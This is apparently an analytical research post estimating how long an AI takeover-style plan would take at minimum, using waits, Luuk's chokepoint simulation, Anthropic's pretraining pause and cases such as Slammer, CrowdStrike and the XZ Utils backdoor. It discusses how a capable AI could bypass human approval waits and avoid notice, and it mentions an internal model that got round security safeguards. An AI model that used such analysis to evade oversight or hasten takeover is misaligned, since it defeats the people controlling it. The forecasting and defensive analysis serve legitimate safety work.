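Counterparties make the largest difference. The wait is about one day if the plan needs any one of those ten replies and 30 days if it needs all of them, so the number of replies needed matters more than anything in steps A to D. Refusals can add even more time. If counterparties refuse half the time and the AI must then approach new ones, it needs two attempts on average, which raises the average floor from 49 days to 79.

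If compute takes two to six weeks, and replies take anywhere from one day to the 52 days needed to hear from all of 100 people, the floor for this plan is between 20 and 99 days. Waiting for counterparties to reply accounts for 51 of the 79 days between those figures. Finding out who has to agree could therefore narrow the range more than a better estimate for compute, and the tests can be ignored for this purpose.

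### Whether the floor belongs to the goal

A critic can accept this arithmetic and still doubt that it limits a capable AI, because an AI pursuing a goal has no reason to follow a plan that a person wrote. It could use an existing model instead of fine-tuning one, which would remove steps B and C and lower the floor to 36 days. If it also found a counterparty who would act in a day, the floor would be seven days.

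Waits can also start earlier. If the counterparties could begin their 30 days at the outset, while the AI was still obtaining compute, the floor would fall from 49 days to 30. If they could start only the first half of their work early, such as identity checks and arranging meetings, the floor would be 34 days. Ordering the compute before finishing the preparation would not change the floor, because it already includes no time for preparation.

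Trying several routes at once saves time when nobody knows in advance which will be quickest. Suppose a supplier is equally likely to take 4 days or 24, an average of 14. Ordering from two such suppliers and using whichever delivers first reduces the average to 9 days, because both are slow only a quarter of the time. If every supplier takes exactly 14 days, a second order saves no time.

People design plans for human speed, which strengthens the critic's case. A human team has no reason to remove a wait that fits into 37 days of slack, so plans written by people, including those in scenarios, are likely to contain many waits that nobody has tried to avoid. A floor calculated from such a plan will tend to be too high for an AI that has a reason to look for alternatives.

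In mathematical terms, the floor for a goal is the lowest floor among all the routes that lead to it. One workable route with a floor of seven days shows that the goal can take as little as seven days. A hundred routes with floors of 49 days don't show that it must take 49, because somebody may have overlooked a quicker one. For a wait to add its full length to the minimum time for a goal, four things have to be true:

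- Every route to the goal needs what the wait produces.
- The wait can't run alongside the other waits that the goal requires.
- Dividing the work or asking more parties doesn't shorten it.
- Money, persuasion or a different supplier can't reduce it any further.

Few of the waits in the five-step plan would meet the conditions. The wait for compute fails the first condition if the AI already has chips, and so does the fine-tuning run if an existing model is good enough. The tests may be necessary on every route, but they run alongside longer waits. The counterparties' 30 days is the most likely to qualify, but only if the goal needs the consent of one particular body with a fixed procedure, rather than that of any one of ten companies.

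A goal can have a minimum time even if each individual wait can be avoided. If every route requires either renting chips, which takes at least 14 days, or getting the consent of an organisation that needs at least 10, the goal takes at least 10 days. This minimum still applies if someone finds a new route, as long as that route also requires one of those two things. A minimum calculated this way will usually be much lower than the minimum for any detailed plan.

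*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) argues that to get round a barrier quickly, a superintelligence has to find a flaw, obtain the information and access it needs to use it, and act before anyone responds. The paper is replying to people who expect a superintelligence to get round every barrier because any sufficiently complex system contains a flaw. Intelligence alone doesn't guarantee success, which also depends on how people built the particular system. That seems right, but it also means that nobody should assume a wait will hold without examining the system that enforces it.

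Parallel attempts also use more money and chips and give people more chances to notice, so a cautious AI like Agent-5 might choose a slower route, although that doesn't change the minimum total wait.

A plan's floor is therefore a good check on a written scenario. If the scenario takes ten days but its steps imply a floor of 49 days, the writer has to change the steps or the dates. Supporting a claim about takeovers in general requires comparing many routes, with most of the effort going into the shortest.

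### A simulation of fixed waits

Luuk also built a simulation in which a more capable agent needs fewer tests but can't make any test shorter. Each agent searches an NK fitness landscape, a standard mathematical model in which the value of one change can depend on others. The agent picks a hypothesis, spends a fixed time testing it, and keeps it if its score improves. Some hypotheses become available only after the agent has confirmed others.

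Luuk represents intelligence by a number β between 0 and 1. With probability β, the agent picks the most useful hypothesis available, and otherwise it picks one at random. If a fraction r of the available hypotheses are useful, the chance that the next test is useful is

β + (1 − β) × r

The main comparison is between an ordinary agent with β = 0.1 and a highly capable one with β = 0.9. If half the hypotheses are useful, the capable agent picks a useful one 95% of the time and the ordinary agent 55%, so the capable agent progresses 1.7 times as fast. If only a tenth are useful, they pick useful ones 91% and 19% of the time, and the capable agent progresses 4.8 times as fast. As useful hypotheses become rarer, this ratio rises toward an upper limit of 0.9/0.1, or nine.

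Two of the scenarios start with most of the necessary knowledge already in place. In the easier one, the capable agent finishes 1.8 times as fast as the ordinary agent. In the harder one, Luuk adds three worthless hypotheses for every real one, and the advantage grows to 7.5 times. These ratios compare completion times, not thinking speeds. The capable agent takes about 12 steps in the easier scenario and 13 in the harder one, so its advantage grows because the ordinary agent slows down, from roughly 22 steps to 98 if the ratios are applied to those times. Knowing that an AI would finish seven times as fast as people is therefore little help in predicting whether it would take a day or a year.

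The length of a test matters far more. An agent that always chooses the best hypothesis finishes in 9.4 units of time in a digital scenario and 902 in a physical one, where each test takes 100 times as long.

Luuk then added ten chokepoints to the digital scenario, where the agent has to wait for authorisation. The capable agent's advantage over the ordinary one fell from 8.6 times to 2.8. For example, if the capable agent needed 10 days and the ordinary one 86, adding 32 days of authorisation to each would bring them to 42 and 118 days, a ratio of 2.8. The same delay would more than quadruple the capable agent's time but lengthen the ordinary agent's by just over a third. The same happens in the five-step plan when compute takes four weeks longer to arrive.

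The simulation is weak evidence about how large these effects would be in practice. Luuk chose the two values of β, and the ninefold ceiling follows from that choice. The fixed time per test is also an assumption, so the simulation can't show whether a capable agent would invent quicker tests. The simulation leaves out competition between agents, knowledge gained by reasoning alone and the reuse of earlier results in new combinations. Luuk presents it as an illustration of his argument, not a model of real AI systems.

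Its agents also cannot get around a chokepoint, whereas the critic of fixed plans would expect a capable AI to look for a way to do so. Luuk accepts that purely digital systems may allow such shortcuts, and recommends adding physical steps, such as keys or approval by several people, to important decisions. He counts anything from minutes to a couple of weeks as fast, and months to years as slow. By that standard, the seven-day version of the five-step plan is fast, and the original falls between fast and slow.

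### Anthropic's delayed training run

A real delay shows how much can depend on slack. In late November, Dario Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic, the company he runs, had postponed pretraining its next model. The delay was to last at least six weeks, from November to January, according to the paragraph reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei wrote that the time would go mainly into protecting the model's parameters and improving its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. By contrast, OpenAI postponed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got round security safeguards, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

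Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include Kokotajlo and Lifland, estimated the effect on a different date, the arrival of dangerous AI capabilities. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the group's model gave a median delay of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher, but that would still leave about 40 of the 42 days with no effect on that date.

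Lifland points out that the pause did not stop Anthropic's research. This is probably most of the explanation, because it gives the delayed run some slack. In the five-step plan, delaying the fine-tuning by six weeks would postpone the end by just five days at s = 1, because step C has 37 days of slack. At the floor, step C has no slack, so the same delay would postpone the end by all 42 days.

Anthropic's next pretraining run seems closer to the first of these cases. During the wait, researchers and existing models can keep designing algorithms, running experiments and improving current models with reinforcement learning. At OpenAI in 2024, final training runs made up only about a tenth of research compute spending, so pausing one run can leave most of a company's research unaffected. According to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover,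 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed shared limits on pretraining and names progress outside pretraining as one difficulty.

The postponed run can also make up some of the delay after it starts. annawang (2026) warns in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* that delaying training creates an "algorithmic overhang", a stock of better methods that the next run can use all at once. Epoch AI's estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year implies a gain of about 13% in six weeks. A company could then train an equally good model with fewer operations, so a 58-day run would take 51 days, recovering seven of the 42 days lost.

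Faster progress would recover more time. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the pace of AI progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled. If the company's algorithms improved at twice the rate Epoch AI estimates, the run would take 45 days and recover 13 days. If their efficiency doubled every month, as in Davidson's simulation of retraining, the run would take 22 days and recover 36, leaving a net delay of about six days.

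At the current pace, better algorithms would account for about a third of the missing 40 days, and work that continues during the pause would have to account for the rest. The forecasters' model probably also gives some weight to faster rates, since Lifland and colleagues expect that AI will be able to replace human AI researchers in 2027.

The run may already have had slack before Anthropic's announcement. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. If so, the pause would cause even less delay, although nothing in Amodei's account suggests this was the case.

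A shorter wait can cause more delay overall if it recurs. Anthropic will also wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using each new frontier model for research on improving later models. Lifland estimates that keeping this rule throughout the takeoff (the period of rapid AI progress) would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The waits add up because each model helps to develop the next.

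The waits don't add up in full, because research continues in the meantime with the best model that has already completed its wait. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's takeoff model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence. A 14-day wait for every model delayed it by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126. In both cases, the total delay is between two and three times a single wait, however many models the takeoff involves. They explain that the delay is this short because the model doing the research is only slightly behind the one that is waiting.

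These estimates all rely on the same group's modelling, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. They also assume that a slightly older model can do nearly the same research as a new one. If a new model could do work that its predecessor could not, each wait would add closer to its full length to the total delay.

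## Checking the estimate against digital operations with known durations

The forecasts about Anthropic's pause come from a model, and nobody can check them until the dates have passed. Other digital operations have finished and have recorded timing, including a computer worm, a faulty update, a slow attack on a software project and several pieces of work done largely by AI. Most of these records give dates but not hours spent thinking, so they are better evidence about W, the external wait, than about C, the thinking time.

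### Slammer and the CrowdStrike update

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. The Slammer worm began to spread slightly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimates that the number of infected computers doubled every 8.5 seconds during the first minute. The worm infected more than 90% of the vulnerable computers within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 computers in all.

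Growing from one computer to 75,000 takes about 16.2 doublings, or 2 minutes 18 seconds at 8.5 seconds each. The real spread took up to four times as long because the copies used so much bandwidth that they slowed one another down, and because fewer vulnerable computers remained to be found.

During those ten minutes, Slammer spread without waiting for people or for replies from other computers. Copies of an earlier worm, Code Red, did wait for replies, so latency limited how fast it spread. Code Red infections doubled every 37 minutes, a doubling time about 260 times as long as Slammer's.

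The ten minutes cover only the last stage. The flaw that Slammer used became public in July 2002, and Microsoft had released a fix before then. The author therefore had about six months to write the worm, though the work may have taken much less time. The owners of the 75,000 computers did not install the fix during those six months.

Many network operators began blocking the worm's traffic within an hour, which is fast for a human response, but by then the worm had already reached almost every computer it could. Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against such worms have to be automatic.

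An AI could not copy itself nearly as fast. Slammer was 376 bytes long, and a two-terabyte model is about five billion times larger. Each copy would take 4.4 hours over a one-gigabit link, so the same 16 doublings would take about three days. Each of the 75,000 computers would also need enough chips to run the model.

The CrowdStrike update of July 2024 reached over a hundred times as many computers from a single source. CrowdStrike sells a security program that regularly fetches new instructions from the company. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released a faulty set of instructions at 04:09 UTC on 19 July and withdrew it at 05:27. Windows computers that received it during those 78 minutes crashed. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) gives their number as 8.5 million, less than 1% of all Windows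 machines. This is an average of about 109,000 for each minute the faulty instructions were available.

Those computers already ran CrowdStrike's program and accepted its instructions automatically, so no customer had to approve anything that morning. CrowdStrike had released the version of the program that could use this type of instruction months earlier, on 28 February. It tested the new feature on 5 March, and four earlier sets of instructions worked as expected. The whole process took 142 days, but most of that time was ordinary business between releases, which someone in a hurry could have skipped.

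CrowdStrike released new versions of the program more slowly. Its own staff used them first, then early adopters, then everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The company now plans to send instructions like those of July to a small group first as well, which adds bake time. If CrowdStrike had waited 12 hours after the first group, as Amazon typically does, it would probably have seen the crashes before most customers received the update.

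Repairing the computers took much longer than crashing them. Withdrawing the instructions protected machines that came online later, but staff had to fix many of the others by hand, and some companies needed days to recover.

### XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a set of data-compression tools included in many versions of the Linux operating system. Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes how a contributor called Jia Tan, probably not a real name, helped with the project for more than two years and then hid malicious code in it.

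| Date | Event | Days since previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2021 | Jia Tan sends a first, harmless contribution | |
| 30 December 2022 | Jia Tan can change the project directly | 427 |
| 23 February 2024 | Jia Tan adds the malicious code | 420 |
| 26 February 2024 | Debian, a version of Linux, accepts it into its first stage | 3 |
| 5 March 2024 | Debian moves it to the second stage | 8 |
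| 28 March 2024 | Andres Freund, an engineer, finds it and warns Debian privately | 23 |
| 29 March 2024 | Freund warns the public | 1 |

The whole operation lasted 882 days. Nobody outside it knows how many hours Jia Tan worked, but the early contributions were small, and a current AI model could probably have written them in a few days. Most of the first 427 days therefore look like external wait, while Collin, who had little time for the project, gradually handed over responsibility.

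The earlier example of waiting for one particular person used an average reply time of 10 days. Jia Tan needed more than 40 times as long to gain access, because it took many exchanges and Collin had to change his view of who should run the project. An estimate for a step like this has to be based on how long people take to trust a newcomer, which is much harder to find out than how long they take to answer an email.

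The next 420 days are harder to explain, since Jia Tan already had access. Some changes in that period may have prepared for the malicious code, but the dates don't show how much of the time those changes required. Late in the operation, programmers were discussing a change to other software that would have defeated the attack. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, has speculated that this hurried the attacker. If he is right, Jia Tan could have acted sooner, and part of the 420 days was caution or ordinary delay.

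The updated package that Debian accepted on 28 February moved to the second stage six days later, within the usual holding period of two to ten days. Nobody found the malicious code in that time, so the wait only delayed it.

An attacker who thought faster could have done little to shorten the time Collin took to decide. Approaching many projects at once might have helped more. An AI whose developer already uses it to write software may not have to wait at all, since it starts with the kind of access that took Jia Tan 14 months to gain.

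### A ten-day research campaign

*An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI agent at Salesforce spent ten days repeating a published experiment while a person checked in once a day. The agent ran about 40 experiments and used 2,215 GPU-hours. The published experiment concerned reinforcement learning in which a model learns from attempts made by an older version of itself. Training becomes unstable if that version is too old, and a correction prevents this. The agent reproduced the result at two model sizes.

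The campaign had five phases, and each had to pass a review before the next began. A central session of the model, called the driver, woke, read the current state of the work, made decisions and gave tasks to other sessions. It then slept for a period it chose. The driver woke 211 times during the eight days it ran on a timer, or about once every 55 minutes.

Nijkamp and colleagues do not separate thinking time from waiting time in the ten days, but the GPU-hours allow a rough estimate. The experiments would have taken 11.5 days on a single server with eight GPUs, so the agent must have had more than eight. They would have taken 5.8 days on 16 GPUs in constant use and 2.9 days on 32. Even with 32 GPUs, faster thinking alone could not have cut the campaign from ten days to a few hours.

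Better thinking shortened one of the waits. Three sessions had tried to train the larger model on one server, and each training step still took 958 seconds. The driver listed six possible causes in order of likelihood and gave a single session new directions every 30 minutes as results came in. By the end of that session, a step took 180 seconds, which would have cut a 100-step run from nearly 27 hours to five.

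The agent asked the person in charge 25 questions, nine of them about decisions that only that person could make. Someone who checks in once a day takes half a day to answer on average. If the agent had stopped all work for each of those nine decisions, it would have been idle for 4.5 of the ten days. The real loss was probably smaller, because the agent kept earlier answers on file and continued with other work. If the person had answered each question within an hour, the nine decisions would have delayed the work by at most nine hours.

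Some idle time came from poor coordination. Twice, a session monitoring an experiment ended before the experiment did, which could leave a server idle until the driver next woke. After the second time, the agent's software stopped sessions from ending early, and the problem did not return.

Nijkamp and colleagues call the campaign an existence proof. It shows that an agent can keep such a project going for ten days, but one success is weak evidence about how long the next project would take or how often an agent would fail.

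### Factoring records and other AI-run work

Each RSA number is the product of two large secret primes. In 1991, a security company published a list of these numbers and challenged people to find the primes. From 2020 until September 2026, the largest one factored had 829 bits (binary digits). Cook (2026) reports in *New RSA number factored* that on 3 September, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition announced the factors of RSA-260, which has 862 bits. In *RSA-896*, Weis (2026) reports that he factored an 896-bit number with Claude on 19 September.

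Lu shared few details at first. Scientific American quoted his claim, perhaps a joke, that he had used only "good old paper and pencil". In *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, kjfriedo credits GPUs and AI agents. In both cases, agents adapted existing programs to run on GPUs. Ivezic (2026) adds in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that Weis used idle GPUs, so he did not have to rent a cluster.

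Both dates mark the end of a computation, and the second computation may have started before the first had finished, so the 16 days between them do not show how long the second one took. One estimate puts the work for one of the two numbers at about 4,900 GPU-days, which would take 1,000 GPUs about five days. By the usual formula for the best known method, the larger number needs about 2.6 times as much arithmetic as the smaller. Whichever number the estimate refers to, each computation would therefore take between about two days and two weeks on 1,000 GPUs.

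That method, the number field sieve, has two long stages. The first is a search that any number of separate machines can share, so it suits idle GPUs well. In the second, the machines solve a huge set of equations by repeating the same operation in sequence, and they have to exchange results as they go. The first stage made up about nine tenths of the computing work for the 2020 record, so extra machines could have sped up most of the computation, but the second stage would soon have limited the gain.

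Checking the answer takes almost no time, since it only requires multiplying the two primes and comparing the result with the original number. Other results take much longer to check. According to *notes on the anthropic cryptographic blogpost*, Anthropic's Mythos model apparently found the main idea for an improved attack on a cipher in three days and refined it over the next few days. Anthropic's researchers then spent hundreds of hours checking it and preparing a paper. For one person, 300 hours would be seven and a half working weeks. An AI acting for itself would not need the paper, but it would still have reason to check whether the result was right.

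People also had to make decisions in an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. The attackers had Claude do 80 to 90% of the work and stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points. Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic's announcement first gave the rate as thousands per second, which the company corrected the next day.

Sending 5,000 requests at three per second takes 28 minutes. The human decisions could have taken far longer. Six decisions at ten minutes each take an hour, while six that each wait until the next day take most of a week. Doubling the request rate would save 14 minutes in either case.

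### Comparing the cases

The table separates the main phase of each operation from what came before it. The number of stages is approximate because someone else could reasonably divide the same events differently.

| Operation | Before the main phase | Main phase | Stages in order | What the main phase waited for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 6 months after the flaw became public | About 10 minutes | 3 | Bandwidth |
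| CrowdStrike update | 142 days after the program version it needed | 78 minutes | 3 | Computers to come online, until staff withdrew it |
| XZ Utils | 847 days of contributions | 34 days, until discovery | 4 | Linux distributions to adopt the new version |
| Research campaign | A published result to repeat | 10 days | 5 | Experiments and a daily human check |
| RSA records | Existing programs and idle GPUs | Probably days to weeks | 3 | Arithmetic |
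| Espionage campaign | Not stated | Not stated | 5 to 7 | 4 to 6 human decisions |

In the fastest cases, everything the main phase needed was already in place. Slammer's targets were online with the flaw unfixed, and CrowdStrike's customers had installed its program long before. The malicious code in XZ Utils also spread quickly once it was ready, reaching Debian within three days. The long delays came earlier, from Jia Tan's effort to gain access and from whatever Jia Tan did in the 14 months after that.

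A scenario that compares an AI takeover to Slammer therefore needs to include how the AI gets access. If the AI starts without access, the 427 days at XZ Utils may be a better comparison than Slammer's ten minutes. If its developer has already given it control of servers and software, the fast cases are more relevant, at least for steps that need no new permission.

Simple arithmetic gave fairly good estimates for the steps that involved only machines. Counting doublings gave 2.3 minutes for Slammer, compared with a true figure of at most ten minutes. Based on the GPU-hours, the experiments in the research campaign would have taken between 2.9 and 5.8 of its ten days, depending on the number of GPUs. The largest error was for XZ Utils, where using an average reply time gave an estimate 40 times too short. This suggests using a much wider range for the time needed to gain trust than for the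 time needed for computation.

These comparisons are easier than a real forecast, because the doubling time and the GPU-hours come from the same records as the results. A stricter test would be to list the steps of a software project before it starts, estimate a range for each wait, and compare the total with the actual finish date. This would also reveal steps the estimator had forgotten, which a check after the event tends to miss.

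### Why the known cases are a biased sample

People remember Slammer because it was the fastest worm anyone had seen, so its speed is not typical of worms. Code Red infected over 359,000 computers, nearly five times as many as Slammer, but even at its initial doubling rate it would have needed more than 11 hours to do so.

Detection can bias the sample towards slow operations. Suppose every secret operation has a 3% chance of discovery each month until it ends. Defenders would discover about 6% of operations lasting two months and 57% of those lasting 28 months, roughly the time Jia Tan took to add the malicious code. If there were equal numbers of each, the discovered cases would include nearly ten long operations for every short one. The average length of known operations would then be much higher than the average for all operations.

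The true chance of discovery varies, and it may be higher for someone in a hurry. Someone who asks for control of a project after a week attracts more suspicion than someone who asks after helping for a year. Fast operations would then appear in the records more often than the example suggests, though many of them would have failed.

Records also leave out preparation that nobody saw, so in this respect known durations are too short. The timeline for XZ Utils, for example, starts with Jia Tan's first public contribution and misses any time spent choosing the project or planning the attack.

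The research campaign and the factoring records have a different bias, since they are public largely because they worked. A company has less reason to write about an agent that gave up after three weeks. The published times are evidence of how quickly such work can go, but the typical attempt may take longer or never finish.

Some cases are also known only through luck. *XZ Utils Backdoor* describes the discovery of the malicious code as more or less accidental. The discovery came only weeks before Debian and Red Hat would have included the code in their main releases. Without it, the best-documented slow case would be missing from the record. Other maintainers may have accepted similar help from someone who moved faster than Jia Tan and hasn't been noticed yet.
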